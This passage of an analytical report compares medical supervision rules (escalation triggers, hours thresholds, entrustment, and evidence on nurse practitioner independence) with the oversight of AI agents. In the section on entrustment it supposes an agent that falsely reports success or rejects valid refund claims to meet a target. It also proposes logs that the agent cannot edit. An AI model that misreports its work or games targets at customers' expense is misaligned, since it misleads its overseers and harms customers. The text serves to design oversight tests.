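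Trainees' willingness to ask for help depends on their relationship with the supervisor, who often also writes their evaluation. In *Preserving professional credibility* (2009), Kennedy and colleagues studied trainees' requests for clinical help in Canadian teaching hospitals. The trainees considered how important the clinical question was, but also how approachable the supervisor seemed and whether asking would make them look less competent.

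Studies of support more generally, including emotional support, report the same fear. In *Exploring Junior Residents' Barriers in Mobilizing Social Capital and Their Coping*, residents worried that asking for support could cost them a place in specialty training, and some had heard supervisors gossip about other residents' performance. A specialist interviewed for *Let's Talk About it* said that residents who admitted to struggling would see it as "a symptom of a failing". These interviews don't show how often residents failed to call about a deteriorating patient, but residents probably still feel this fear when deciding whether to call.

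ACGME requires programs to provide a psychologically safe environment, in which people can ask for help without fear of humiliation. This is sensible but hard to enforce, and a resident who doesn't know that anything is wrong won't ask for help, however kind the supervisor is.

### Mandatory call triggers

Hospitals therefore also name events after which residents must call, regardless of their own judgment. Because the call is required, a resident who makes it isn't admitting weakness. These events might include a transfer to intensive care, a fall in blood pressure below a set level, or a death. The University of Minnesota's *Supervision Policy* refers surgical residents to a "When to Call the Attending" card for their intensive care rotation.

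ACGME already requires programs to set guidelines for when residents must contact a supervisor. ACGME's *Common Program Requirements (Residency) Tracked Changes Copy* (2026), a proposed revision from September, would have each program's policy define how and when residents report a patient's complexity, severity and changes in condition.

Triggers can make calls much more reliable. Arriaga and colleagues (2011) studied a set of communication rules, including triggers for calling the attending, at Harvard-affiliated teaching hospitals. Residents failed to notify an attending of roughly a third of critical events before the change and about 2 percent afterwards. The study measured communication, so it doesn't prove that patients did better.

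A much larger trial shows that triggers can fail. In *Introduction of the medical emergency team (MET) system* (2005), Hillman and colleagues randomly assigned 12 of 23 Australian hospitals to introduce an emergency team. Staff could call the team when a patient's breathing, pulse or blood pressure crossed set limits, or when they were worried about the patient. These hospitals had 8.7 emergency calls per 1,000 admissions, compared with 3.1 in the other hospitals, but the combined rate of cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned transfers to intensive care was about the same in both groups.

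One likely reason is that staff often didn't call the team. They called it for only 30 percent of the patients who met the criteria and later went to intensive care. The limits were fixed, but a busy nurse or doctor still had to take the measurements, recognize that they met the criteria, and make the call.

### When an AI agent asks for help

An AI agent that runs unattended and stops when it needs advice is under indirect supervision. Its developer can let the agent decide when to ask (self-triggered escalation) or set fixed conditions that send the case to a person (rule-triggered escalation). An agent has no career to protect, so it might judge when to call better than a nervous resident would, but only if it can recognize when a case is beyond its ability.

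Current models differ widely in how often they guess instead of answering "I don't know." Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures how often a model does this on factual questions it can't answer correctly. The firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reported rates of 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reported 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

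Suppose an agent receives 500 tasks a day and 100 of them are beyond it. If the rates carried over, an agent that guessed on 4 percent of those 100 tasks would ask for help with 96 and get four wrong without warning. One that guessed on 59 percent would ask for help with 41 and get 59 wrong without warning.

The rates may not carry over to delegated work, because the test covers facts. A model that responds "I don't know" when asked for a date may still misinterpret its user's instructions without detecting the mistake. This mistake is closer to a beginner's missed diagnosis, because there is no obvious gap in knowledge to report.

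Scoring may explain some of the guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai and colleagues point out that most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a chance *p* of being right then earns *p* points on average, so guessing always scores better than saying "I don't know". If a wrong answer instead loses *k* points, a guess earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*k* on average, which is positive only when *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). With a penalty of three points, the model should answer only if it is more than 75 percent sure. Residents who hide their doubts from the person grading them respond to a somewhat similar incentive.

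### Which work needs a fixed trigger

The same reasoning gives a rule for when an agent should ask. If a mistake costs *L*, an interruption costs *c*, and the agent is right with probability *p*, it should ask when (1 − *p*)*L* is greater than *c*. Suppose an interruption costs $5 of someone's time. If a mistake costs $10, the agent should ask when it is less than 50 percent sure, so a rough sense of its own ability is enough. If a mistake costs $1,000, it should ask unless it is at least 99.5 percent sure. An agent that believes it is 99.9 percent sure but is right only 95 percent of the time will go ahead without asking, and its mistakes will cost an average of $50 per $1,000-risk task.

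Relying on the agent to ask for help is therefore most reasonable when mistakes do little harm and are easy to notice and undo. As the stakes rise, the agent has to judge its own reliability more accurately than anyone has good reason to assume it can. The table applies this to common kinds of work. It is an inference from the clinical evidence and the arithmetic, and no trial has compared these arrangements.

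| Work | What should bring in a person |
|---|---|
| Drafting, searching or sorting, where the user will see and can correct the result | The agent's own request |
| An action that is expensive or impossible to undo | A fixed stop before the action |
| Routine work that shows signs of trouble, such as a second failed attempt or a customer who comes back with the same complaint | A fixed trigger based on the event |
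| A long investigation in which nobody can list the warning signs in advance | A scheduled check at the end of each stage |

The Australian trial suggests that separate software should detect the event and alert the person. An agent told to report its second failed attempt has to count its attempts and judge which ones failed, much as hospital staff had to apply the criteria themselves. A program that reads the agent's log can do both without relying on the agent's judgement, as long as the agent can't edit the log. The scheduled checks follow the French model, in which physicians discussed cases whether or not anyone was worried.

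Fixed triggers also produce false alarms, which add to overlaps between agents and to approval fatigue. It makes sense to have a few triggers tied to serious harm and to drop any that rarely lead a supervisor to change anything.

A company can test how far it can rely on an agent to ask for help by giving it tasks it can't properly complete alone. One might refer to a missing file, another might contain contradictory instructions, and a third might require a decision only the user can make. If the agent asks for help with nearly all of them, the company has some reason to let it decide when to ask for help on similar low-stakes work. If it invents the contents of the missing file, the company should add a fixed check that required files exist before the agent starts.

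## Independence thresholds: hours, cases and judged competence

Most practitioners earn more independence as they gain experience. State laws usually set the threshold in hours worked. Specialties built around procedures often count cases, and residency programs rely more on supervisors' judgement of whether a trainee is ready.

### Hours of practice

*38th Annual APRN Legislative Update* (Phillips, 2026) lists 21 states where nurse practitioners must work for a set period after getting a license before the law loosens its oversight requirements. (APRNs, or advanced practice registered nurses, include nurse practitioners and nurse anesthetists.) Many states have similar rules for physician assistants.

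| State | Profession | Hours before the law loosens |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Nurse practitioner | 750 |
| Minnesota | Nurse practitioner | 2,080 |
| Wisconsin | Nurse practitioner | 3,840, plus 3,840 as a nurse |
| New Jersey | Nurse practitioner | 5,000 |
| Arkansas | Nurse practitioner | 6,240 |
| Colorado | PA | 5,000 |
| Delaware | PA | 6,000 |
| Arizona | PA | 8,000 |
| Utah | PA | 8,500 |

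A full-time year is about 2,000 hours, so a nurse practitioner in Colorado waits less than five months and a PA in Utah waits more than four years. New Jersey's rule covers primary care and behavioral health, according to CM&F Group's *NP Full Practice Authority in 2026* (2026). Wisconsin's took effect in September 2026, but *Wisconsin lets APRNs practice without physicians* (Reynolds, 2026) points out that Medicare's billing rules may still require a physician.

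Reaching the threshold doesn't always make a PA independent. An Arizona PA with 8,000 hours no longer needs a supervision agreement but must still collaborate with other clinicians as patients' conditions require. According to *Five States' Laws*, a guide from the malpractice insurer MICA, a Colorado PA with 5,000 hours moves from a supervisory agreement to a looser collaborative one. PAs in Colorado's major trauma centers stay under a supervisory agreement however many hours they have.

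Several states also give less weight to old or unrelated experience. The Arizona Legislature's *32-2536. Physician assistants; documentation; certification; rules* generally requires the 8,000 hours to fall within the previous five years, and a PA who moves to a substantially different specialty may need a supervision agreement again. Colorado requires 3,000 hours in the new field, and Utah requires 4,000.

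### Evidence for the numbers

Many of the numbers look like calendar time converted into hours. Minnesota's 2,080 hours is exactly one year of 40-hour weeks, and Arkansas's 6,240 is exactly three. In Arizona, a committee raised the bill's threshold from 6,000 hours to 8,000, and the Arizona House of Representatives' *HB 2043*, a summary of the bill, doesn't give a reason for either number. An early version of an Alaska PA bill set a threshold of 4,000 hours, but by February 2026 the exemption depended on the PA's workplace instead.

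The same state can also treat similar professions very differently. Delaware dropped its 4,000-hour requirement for nurse practitioners in 2021, then set a 6,000-hour requirement for PAs in 2026. AAPA reports that bills pending in mid-2026 would set the PA threshold at 2,000 hours in Massachusetts and 1,000 in Michigan. Michigan's threshold would be one-eighth of Arizona's, a gap that is unlikely to reflect a real difference in how quickly PAs become safe.

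CHCF's *Transition to Practice for California's Nurse Practitioners* (2021), a brief from a health care foundation, concludes that the evidence so far doesn't show that a required period of supervised practice improves care. Phillips, who wrote it, is a nurse practitioner who favors fewer restrictions. The studies in the brief mainly compare states that restrict nurse practitioners with states that don't, so they can't show whether 4,000 hours is safer than 2,000. The NP Roundtable (2019), a group of nurse practitioner organizations, opposes any mandatory hours after licensing.

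Some evidence suggests that clinical hours matter during training. Idzik (2026), in *Impact of Direct Patient Care Clinical Hours on NP Certification Pass Rates*, analyzed 769 program reports and found that programs with more clinical hours had higher exam pass rates. Each additional hour was associated with roughly 1 percent higher odds that every student in a family nurse practitioner program passed the first time. But the doctoral programs required about 800 hours and the master's programs about 630, and the model didn't adjust for degree type, so doctoral students may have passed more often for other reasons. The study measured exam results, and Idzik notes that no one has linked individual students' hours to patient outcomes.

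Even if experience makes practitioners safer, the improvement is probably gradual, with no sudden change at 8,000 hours. Researchers could therefore use the legal thresholds to study the effect of supervision. PAs with 7,900 and 8,100 hours have nearly the same experience, but in Arizona only the second group can work without a supervision agreement. If the second group's patients did worse, that would suggest the agreement had been protecting them.

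The waiting period also has drawbacks. Nine states told Phillips about significant barriers, including physicians who charge high fees for supervision and rural areas with no physician available. According to a campaign sheet for Minnesota's *Transition-to-Practice Repeal Act* (2026), nurse-led clinics can't hire new graduates, even those who trained there, because the first 2,080 hours must be in a setting that also employs a physician.

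Hours are easy to count, and a supervisor who dislikes someone can't easily distort them. A practitioner who sees two patients an hour will see 16,000 in 8,000 hours, enough to encounter some rare diseases, but the hours don't show whether the practitioner recognized them. The Code of Virginia's *Physician assistants; authorization to practice without a practice agreement* (2026) partly addresses this by requiring a physician to certify that the physician assistant worked the equivalent of three full-time years in one specialty and met the applicable standards.

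### Case counts and learning curves

Counting procedures measures a skill more directly than counting hours. In a 1998 study, Konrad and colleagues recorded how often 11 first-year anesthesia residents succeeded at several procedures. On average, the residents placed a breathing tube successfully 90 percent of the time after 57 attempts, but 18 percent of them still needed help after 80. Epidurals were harder, and residents succeeded only 80 percent of the time after 90 attempts. A fixed threshold of 57 breathing tubes would release some residents from supervision too early and hold back others who had learned quickly.

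Official minimums can also be well below the number of procedures trainees need to become competent. US general surgery residents must perform 50 colonoscopies, while gastroenterologists' guidelines long recommended at least 140 before a trainee's competence was assessed. Sedlack (2011) found that Mayo Clinic trainees needed about 275 on average to meet minimum standards.

For some operations, surgeons keep improving long after they can complete the procedure. Vickers and colleagues (2007) studied 7,765 men who had their prostates removed by 72 surgeons. The estimated chance that the cancer returned within five years was 17.9 percent if the surgeon had done 10 such operations before and 10.7 percent if the surgeon had done 250. Results improved little after that. Surgeons have to operate on someone to gain this experience, so a 250-operation threshold wouldn't solve the problem, but a supervisor's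 help during the early operations might.

Surgeons also learn slowly when outcomes take years to appear. A resident knows within a minute whether a breathing tube is in the right place, but the prostate surgeon may have done another 200 operations before the first cancer returns. A case count is therefore most useful when someone also records the results and promptly reports them to the practitioner.

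### Entrustment decisions

Residency programs increasingly judge readiness one task at a time. In 2005 Olle ten Cate, a Dutch specialist in medical education, introduced the entrustable professional activity (EPA), a unit of work that a supervisor can hand over to a trainee who has shown the necessary competence. Admitting a patient with pneumonia or giving an anesthetic to a healthy adult could each be an EPA. Communication is not an EPA because it is a general ability that many tasks require.

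For each EPA, the program decides how much supervision the trainee needs, usually on a five-level scale.

| Level | What the trainee may do | The supervisor's role |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Observe | Does the task |
| 2 | Do the task under direct supervision | Stays in the room |
| 3 | Do the task under indirect supervision | Comes quickly if needed |
| 4 | Do the task unsupervised | May review the work later |
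| 5 | Supervise others doing the task | Has handed over the supervision too |

A resident can be at level 4 for admitting pneumonia patients and level 2 for draining fluid from a lung, whereas a law that sets an hours threshold typically loosens supervision for nearly everything at once.

Gin, Holzhausen and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical foundations of trust and entrustment in health professions education*, distinguish two kinds of entrustment decision. Supervisors make everyday decisions, such as whether to leave the room during a procedure, while training programs make higher-stakes decisions about whether a trainee is ready for more responsibility. In the US, a committee of at least three faculty members reviews each resident's progress.

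The committee can draw on direct observation, patient records, test results and comments from nurses and patients. Supervisors can also discuss a recent case with the resident and change the facts. They might ask a resident who treated a straightforward pneumonia what they would have done differently if the patient had been pregnant or had stopped responding to the antibiotic. The answer gives some information about how the resident would handle situations they haven't met yet, which a count of past cases can't.

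### How reliable the judgements are

Individual judgements of performance are not very reliable. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026), a paper on AI examiners, cites research on a British clinical exam for physicians in which examiners' strictness alone changed about one pass-or-fail result in 25. It also cites a study from five medical schools in which pairs of examiners often disagreed about identical performances.

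Assessments may be more reliable when supervisors are asked directly how much supervision a trainee needs. Weller and colleagues (2014) analyzed 338 assessments of anesthesia trainees in which supervisors gave conventional scores and judged how independently the trainee could have handled the case. The judgements of independence were much more reliable than conventional scores had been in earlier studies. Anesthesiologists decide every day whether they can leave the operating room, so this question was probably more familiar to them than a general rating.

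Averaging several supervisors' judgements also helps. If one rating has a reliability of 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1, the average of *n* independent ratings has a reliability of

0.2*n* / (1 + 0.2(*n* − 1))

Ten ratings therefore reach about 0.71. The formula assumes that the supervisors' errors are unrelated, so averaging won't remove a prejudice they all share, and it won't help much if they have all heard the same story about the trainee's first week.

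Expert judgements of skill can predict patient outcomes. Birkmeyer and colleagues (2013) asked 20 weight-loss surgeons in Michigan for a video of one operation each, then had other surgeons rate their skill without knowing whose video they were watching. Complications affected 14.5 percent of patients treated by the lowest-rated quarter of surgeons and 5.2 percent of those treated by the highest-rated quarter. Most ordinary entrustment decisions are made less carefully than these ratings, but the study shows that experts can detect differences that a count of hours alone would not reveal.

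### Qualities besides skill

Supervisors also have to decide whether they can rely on a trainee when nobody is watching. Gin, Holzhausen and colleagues start from a general theory in which trustworthiness consists of ability, benevolence and integrity. They then describe a model for trainees called A RICH:

- agency: acting when something needs doing, even outside one's strict duties
- reliability: consistent, conscientious behavior
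- integrity: honesty and putting the patient's interests first
- capability: being able to do the task in varied circumstances
- humility: knowing one's limits, asking for help and learning from mistakes

Humility matters especially because a supervisor can usually still step in. A slightly less skilled resident who calls for help early may be safer than a more skilled one who never calls. A supervisor may at first trust a trainee because of credentials or a first impression, and later develop what Gin and colleagues call grounded trust, which rests on accumulated experience of the trainee's work. Supervisors also differ in how much risk they tolerate, so two of them may reasonably give the same trainee different amounts of freedom.

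*Entrustment and EPAs for Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Gin, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) proposes judging AI tools in a similar way. A tool's role would depend on its ability (accurate performance of the task), integrity (transparency and honesty) and benevolence (alignment with ethical principles). The paper also proposes an entrustment scale specifically for AI. It addresses work in medical education, such as screening medical school applications, and doesn't establish that the approach would make patient care or other delegated work safe.

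For an AI agent, ability is the easiest of the three to test. A company could test integrity by giving the agent a task it cannot complete and comparing its report with the log of what it did. An agent that claims success fails the test, even if it does most other tasks well. Benevolence is harder to test, but a company might use a task where the agent can meet its target at the customer's expense, such as reducing refund costs by rejecting valid claims. These tests are inferences from the clinical model, and good behavior in a few staged cases is weak evidence about an agent's motives, if it has any.

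### What a clean record can prove

However a program defines competence, it eventually has to decide how many successful cases are enough. Suppose that a practitioner or agent makes an error in a share *p* of cases, independently each time. The chance of *n* cases with no errors is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find how large *p* could be without making a clean record very surprising, set this chance to 5 percent:

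(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If an agent completes n cases without an error, the 95 percent upper limit on its error rate is about 3/n, which is often called the rule of three. The limit is 1.2 percent after 250 clean cases and 0.3 percent after 1,000. An agent with an error rate above 1.2 percent would complete 250 cases without an error less than 5 percent of the time.

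In practice, most rules allow a few errors. Consider a rule that requires a concordance rate above 98 percent over 250 cases, the length of one phase in a Utah AI prescribing pilot. The system can have at most four disagreements with its reviewer, because five would put it at exactly 98 percent. The binomial formula gives its chance of passing:

| True disagreement rate | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
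| 1% | 89% |
| 2% | 44% |
| 3% | 13% |
| 5% | 0.5% |

The rule reliably stops a system that disagrees with its reviewer 5 percent of the time. It is less reliable near the threshold. A system with a true disagreement rate of 3 percent passes about one time in eight, and one with a true rate of 1 percent fails about one time in nine. Extending the test to 1,000 cases would cut the 3 percent system's chance of passing to about 2 percent.

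Retesting weakens the rule, because a company that can keep submitting the 3 percent system for new 250-case tests has about a 50 percent chance of passing at least once in five attempts. A regulator should count the failed attempts as well, or require a longer test after each failure.

### Errors that the count misses

A concordance rate treats all disagreements alike. Four disagreements over the wording of an instruction would give a system the same 98.4 percent score as four fatal overdoses. A sensible rule would count serious errors separately, and a single serious error might be enough to end the test.

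Serious errors may be too rare to appear during a trial period. If a system makes a fatal mistake in one case in 5,000, the chance of seeing one is only about 5 percent in 250 cases and 18 percent in 1,000. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cases without a fatal mistake. A clinician who sees 20 patients a day would need more than six years to see that many, and a reviewer would have to check every case. Medicine relies on training, task lists and available supervisors partly because no practical trial period could rule out such errors.

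The test cases may also be easier than the later work. Suppose a system errs in 0.5 percent of easy cases and 10 percent of hard ones. If all 250 test cases are easy, it has a 99 percent chance of passing. If half of its later cases are hard, its error rate will be 5.25 percent, more than ten times the rate in the test. This can happen without anyone cheating, because a cautious company starts with easy cases and patients with complicated conditions may avoid a new service.

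The formulas also assume independent cases. If 250 cases come from 25 patients with ten near-identical requests each, they may provide little more evidence than 25 independent cases, and the upper limit after a clean record is then about 11 percent. Agreement doesn't prove correctness, since the reviewer can make the same mistake or just accept the system's answer.

### Thresholds for AI agents

Hours of operation are a poor basis for deciding how much independence to give an AI agent, because it might finish 500 tasks in an hour or wait all day for one. Case counts work better, but mainly as evidence for the agent's supervisor. Placing a fiftieth breathing tube gives a resident practice as well as providing evidence of skill, whereas an agent whose underlying model stays fixed may learn nothing from processing its fiftieth refund.

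The EPA approach of setting a threshold for each task seems especially useful. If the imaginary company's agent issues 250 correct refunds of up to $50 each, the upper limit on its error rate is 1.2 percent. At 100 refunds a day, that limit means about one mistake a day, costing up to $60 a day on average, which the company may accept. But after 250 correct permanent deletions of customer records, the agent could still be wrong once in every 84 deletions. Few companies could collect the tens of thousands of correct deletions needed to rule out a much smaller risk, so a person should probably keep approving them.

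The test should also measure consistency. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 AI models on 544 simple questions, in 136 groups of four closely related versions. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. The researchers then calculated how often a model would answer all four versions correctly on four tries each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row. The top five averaged 86 percent.

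Small differences in single-try accuracy can become large differences in consistency. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind on consistency. Some of the wider gap is arithmetic, since a model that was right 97 percent of the time, with independent errors, would get all 16 answers right only 61 percent of the time. The top models did better than that because their failures clustered on particular questions.

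Repeating one question therefore reveals less than also trying different versions of it. Among the 12 best models, 61 to 85 percent of the groups with any failure had failures on only one of the four versions. A company could test its refund agent by running each request several times and also varying the customer's name, the order of the facts and the wording. The agent would pass a case only if it handled every version correctly every time.

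These figures don't estimate error rates at work, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one earlier model had gotten wrong. About 73 percent of the wrong answers involved visual perception, so an agent that reads only text might do better. People are poor judges of which cases will be hard for a model. In the study, people did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, while counting objects in a picture was much easier for people than for the models. A company that picks test cases by what its staff find difficult could miss the agent's weak points.

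Agents' results on individual tasks can vary between runs. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), only 79 percent of individual tests gave the same verdict in all three runs, although the models' average scores barely changed. An average may be enough for choosing between two agents, but a company about to stop checking an agent's work needs to know how consistent its results are on individual tasks.

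### Losing independence

A surgeon's good record can end suddenly. In 1994 the London heart surgeon Marc de Leval and colleagues published an analysis of his results in a difficult operation on newborns. After about 50 operations with very few deaths, several babies died close together. De Leval retrained with a surgeon who had better results, and the death rate fell again. The analysis used statistical charts that track results case by case, which can reveal a cluster of failures much earlier than an annual average can.

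Medicine has several ways to restrict a practitioner after poor performance. A supervisor can put a resident back under direct supervision the same day. A hospital can start a focused review of a physician's work, require another physician to attend certain procedures, or withdraw permission to do them. US hospitals must report a restriction on a physician's privileges to a national database if it concerns competence or conduct and lasts more than 30 days, so that a dangerous physician can't simply move to another hospital.

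Licensing boards can restrict a practitioner's work everywhere in the state, but they act more slowly. The Alaska Legislature's *CS for Senate Bill No. 89* (2026) allows the state medical board, after a hearing, to sanction a PA or physician for professional incompetence, gross negligence or repeated negligent conduct. The board can also act on a restriction imposed in another state. If a practitioner voluntarily surrenders a license, the board can return it only after finding the person competent to resume practice.

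The hearing protects a person's livelihood from false accusations. An AI agent has no livelihood to lose, so a company can reasonably restrict it on suspicion and investigate afterwards. If several departments use the same agent, a serious failure in one is also a reason to restrict it in the others. These are inferences from the clinical rules, but they take little effort to apply.

For minor errors, the company needs a threshold that chance alone won't often trigger. Suppose it audits 100 of the agent's tasks each month, finds every error in them, and restores human approval after four or more errors. An agent with a 1 percent error rate would trigger the rule in about 2 percent of months, and at least once in about 20 percent of years. If its error rate rose to 5 percent, the rule would have a 74 percent chance of catching the change within one month and a 93 percent chance within two.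 A single serious error, such as a wrong deletion, should be enough to restore human approval.

The restriction can apply to one task, just as a surgeon may lose permission for one operation and continue with others. An agent that refunds the wrong customer might go back to asking for approval before every refund while it continues to sort invoices alone. To regain its independence after a repair or a change of model version, it should pass a test with new cases, including many of the kind it got wrong, because passing the old cases again would show only that those had been fixed.

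## What happened when supervision rules were loosened

Many states have removed or reduced supervision requirements over the past thirty years, and these changes are the closest thing medicine has to an experiment on whether the rules work. The debate often confuses the question of whether delegated practitioners do as well as physicians with the question of whether legally required supervision changes patient outcomes.

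Comparing nurse practitioners with physicians doesn't show whether a supervision law protects patients. Nurse practitioners could do worse than physicians in a state whose law is useless because the supervising physician signs an agreement once a year and never opens a chart. They could also do just as well as physicians because a supervisor catches their mistakes, in which case dropping the law would harm patients. To measure the law's effect, researchers have to compare similar practitioners under different rules or follow what happens when the rules change.

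### Nurse practitioners and physicians in primary care

In the best-known comparison, published in 2000, Mundinger and colleagues enrolled 1,316 adults in New York who had been to an emergency department or urgent care center and had no regular source of care. They randomly assigned each patient to a nurse practitioner or a physician for ongoing care. Both groups of clinicians had the same authority and productivity requirements.

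Six months later, the two groups of patients were about equally healthy. Their test results for diabetes and asthma didn't differ significantly, nor did their use of health services over a year. Among patients with high blood pressure, diastolic pressure (the lower number in a reading) averaged 82 under nurse practitioners and 85 under physicians, a small difference in the nurse practitioners' favor.

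Physicians weren't persuaded. In an editorial quoted in FPM's *NPs rival MDs in primary care, says study* (2000), the internist Harold Sox called the evidence that nurse practitioners and physicians are interchangeable "far from convincing". The AMA objected that the patients were mostly healthy, middle-aged Hispanic women, according to California Healthline's *JAMA: Nurses' Primary Care Outcomes Rival MDs'*. Six months is also a short time to judge diabetes treatment.

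The trial is weaker still as evidence about supervision laws. New York removed its requirement for a written agreement with a physician in 2015, according to a table of state laws in *The Impact of Nurse Practitioner Autonomy on Patient Sorting and Health Outcomes* (Ahn, 2025). The trial's "independent" nurse practitioners therefore worked under a law that still required such an agreement.

Later trials have mostly had results similar to those of Mundinger and colleagues. The latest version of Cochrane's *Nurses as substitutes for doctors in primary care* (2018) covers 18 randomized trials, all but one from high-income countries. It concludes that nurses probably achieve similar or better health outcomes, with slightly higher patient satisfaction and longer consultations. Nurse-led care may also lead to slightly fewer deaths among some patients, but the review rates the evidence for this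 as low in certainty and the evidence on costs as very low. In many of the trials, the nurses could get advice from a doctor, so the results mainly describe nurses who had that support.

Hospital trials had similar results. *Substitution of nurses for physicians in the hospital setting* (Butler, Kirwan and colleagues, 2026) found little to no difference between care by nurses and care led by physicians. *Identifying indicators sensitive to primary healthcare nurse practitioner practice* (Kilpatrick, Tchouaket and colleagues, 2023) examined 44 systematic reviews and found that nurse practitioners' results were equal or better on almost every measure. However, only 19 of those reviews had a low risk of bias, and combining reviews doesn't correct flaws in the underlying studies.

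### Emergency departments at Veterans Affairs

The strongest evidence against equivalence comes from a harder setting, emergency departments. In December 2016 the Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals and clinics for US military veterans, let its nurse practitioners work without physician supervision regardless of state law. *The Productivity of Professions* (Chan and Chen, 2022) examined 1.1 million daytime visits to 44 of the agency's emergency departments over the next three years. Patients saw one of 156 nurse practitioners or 1,348 physicians.

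A simple comparison makes the nurse practitioners look much better because the departments gave them healthier patients. To compare similar patients, Chan and Chen used the staff schedule. Departments set their schedules months ahead, and people who fall ill don't know how many nurse practitioners will be working that day. Chan and Chen compared patients who came to the same department at similar times of the year, week and day, but when different numbers of nurse practitioners were on duty. Those patients were similar in age, vital signs and medical history, as they would be if they had been assigned at random.

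One more nurse practitioner on duty raised a patient's chance of seeing one by 18.6 percentage points. To get the effect on patients who switched to a nurse practitioner, the researchers in effect divide the average change across all patients by 0.186. For instance, if the average stay is 3.3 minutes longer on days with an extra nurse practitioner, patients who switched must have stayed about 18 minutes longer.

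| | Simple averages, nurse practitioners and physicians | Estimated effect of seeing a nurse practitioner |
|---|---|---|
| Length of stay | 120 and 175 minutes | 18 minutes longer (11%) |
| Cost of the visit | $813 and $978 | $66 more (7%) |
| Preventable hospitalization within 30 days | 0.8% and 1.4% | 0.25 percentage points more (20%) |

A preventable hospitalization is one that good outpatient care could probably have avoided. The increase in the last row equals one more of these for every 400 patients. The effect on deaths was too uncertain to be useful. About 1.2 percent of all patients died within 30 days, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the effect ran from 0.34 percentage points fewer deaths to 0.11 points more.

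The method works only if the schedule affects patients solely by changing who treats them. It would fail if, for example, nurse practitioners kept interrupting the physicians with questions and slowed everyone down. Chan and Chen checked this with patients who arrived between 5 and 8 a.m., before most nurse practitioners started work, and whose stays ran into the nurse practitioners' shift. Those patients did no worse on days when nurse practitioners came in.

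Nurse practitioners also ordered more scans and consulted specialists more often. This is a sensible response to being less sure, and it accounts for some of the extra time and money. The gap in time and cost was smaller for simpler cases. The gap in length of stay also narrowed among clinicians who had seen more patients, but the gap in preventable hospitalizations did not. Nurse practitioners earn about half as much as physicians, but giving them a quarter of the emergency patients would still have cost the system an estimated $129 million more a year.

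Productivity varied much more within each profession than between the two. Patients of a physician at the 25th percentile of productivity cost around $900,000 more a year than patients of a physician at the 75th, about three times the average gap between the professions. A randomly chosen nurse practitioner would be more productive than a randomly chosen physician up to 38 percent of the time. Yet within each profession, the more productive clinicians did not get noticeably harder cases or higher pay.

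This variation makes small trials less reliable, including Mundinger's, which had only seven nurse practitioners and 17 physicians. If productivity follows a bell curve with the same spread in both professions, 38 percent implies an average gap of about 0.43 standard deviations. The difference between the averages of seven and 17 randomly chosen clinicians has a standard error of √(1/7 + 1/17), or about 0.45 standard deviations. So even if a gap that large existed in primary care, the seven nurse practitioners would do at least as well as the 17 physicians about one time in six, no matter how many patients the trial recruited.

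Chan and Chen's results are good evidence that nurse practitioners were, on average, less productive than physicians in these emergency departments. The results don't show that supervision would have helped, because the study included no supervised nurse practitioners for comparison. In an interview with the AMA, reported in Smith's *Author of landmark study on NPs in ED*, Chan said that asking what happens when a state allows independent practice "is not the same" as asking what happens when a patient sees a nurse practitioner. Chan also listed whether supervision narrows the gap as one of the questions still to study.

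### What changed when states changed their laws

Studies of the laws themselves usually compare states before and after a change. Suppose the share of adults with a recent checkup rises from 65 to 70 percent in states that drop a supervision requirement and from 64 to 66 percent in states that keep it. The first group gained five points and the second gained two, so researchers credit the change in the law with the extra three. This works only if both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which nobody can check directly. For example, a state might expand health insurance in the same year it drops the requirement, which could also increase checkups.

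It's still far better than comparing states at one moment. AONL's *States with full practice authority for NPs have better population health*, from an association of nurse leaders, reports that states with looser laws rank higher for health. That may be true, but states also differ in wealth and many other ways that could explain the ranking.

Traczynski and Udalova (2018), in *Nurse practitioner independence, health care utilization, and health outcomes*, used the timing of state laws that let nurse practitioners work independently. They found more routine checkups, better care by several measures and less emergency room use for conditions that outpatient care can manage. According to The Journalist's Resource, in the two years after independence, the probability that an adult had had a checkup in the past year rose by 3.3 percentage points, and the number of adults who rated their care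 as excellent rose by 8.6 percent. Patients may rate care as excellent because they got an appointment quickly, so higher ratings don't prove that the medicine improved.

Alexander and Schnell (2019) studied laws that let nurse practitioners prescribe without a physician's oversight. Afterward, people reported better mental health, and fewer died from causes related to mental health, including suicide. The improvements were concentrated in places with few psychiatrists, which makes the result more believable, since a new prescriber matters most where prescribers were scarce.

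Benjamin McMichael, a law professor, has found benefits for physical health too. Ahn cites a 2023 paper in which McMichael found fewer deaths from causes that medical care can prevent. In *The Impact of Scope of Practice Laws on Healthcare*, a talk to nursing regulators, McMichael (2026) presented hospital records from more than 20 states between 2010 and 2019. After states granted nurse practitioners full practice authority, hospital admissions for diabetes and high blood pressure fell. The results for asthma and chronic lung disease were weaker, and admissions for heart failure may have risen, though the estimate was too imprecise to tell.

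McMichael also checked how long admitted patients stayed in the hospital. If better access keeps the mildest cases out, the patients still admitted should be sicker on average and stay longer. Suppose 20 patients would have stayed two days each and 80 would have stayed five, an average of 4.4 days. Without the 20 mild cases, the average rises to five. Stays for diabetes and high blood pressure did get longer. Longer stays could also mean that patients arrived in worse condition after poor care, but poor care would be unlikely to reduce admissions at the same time.

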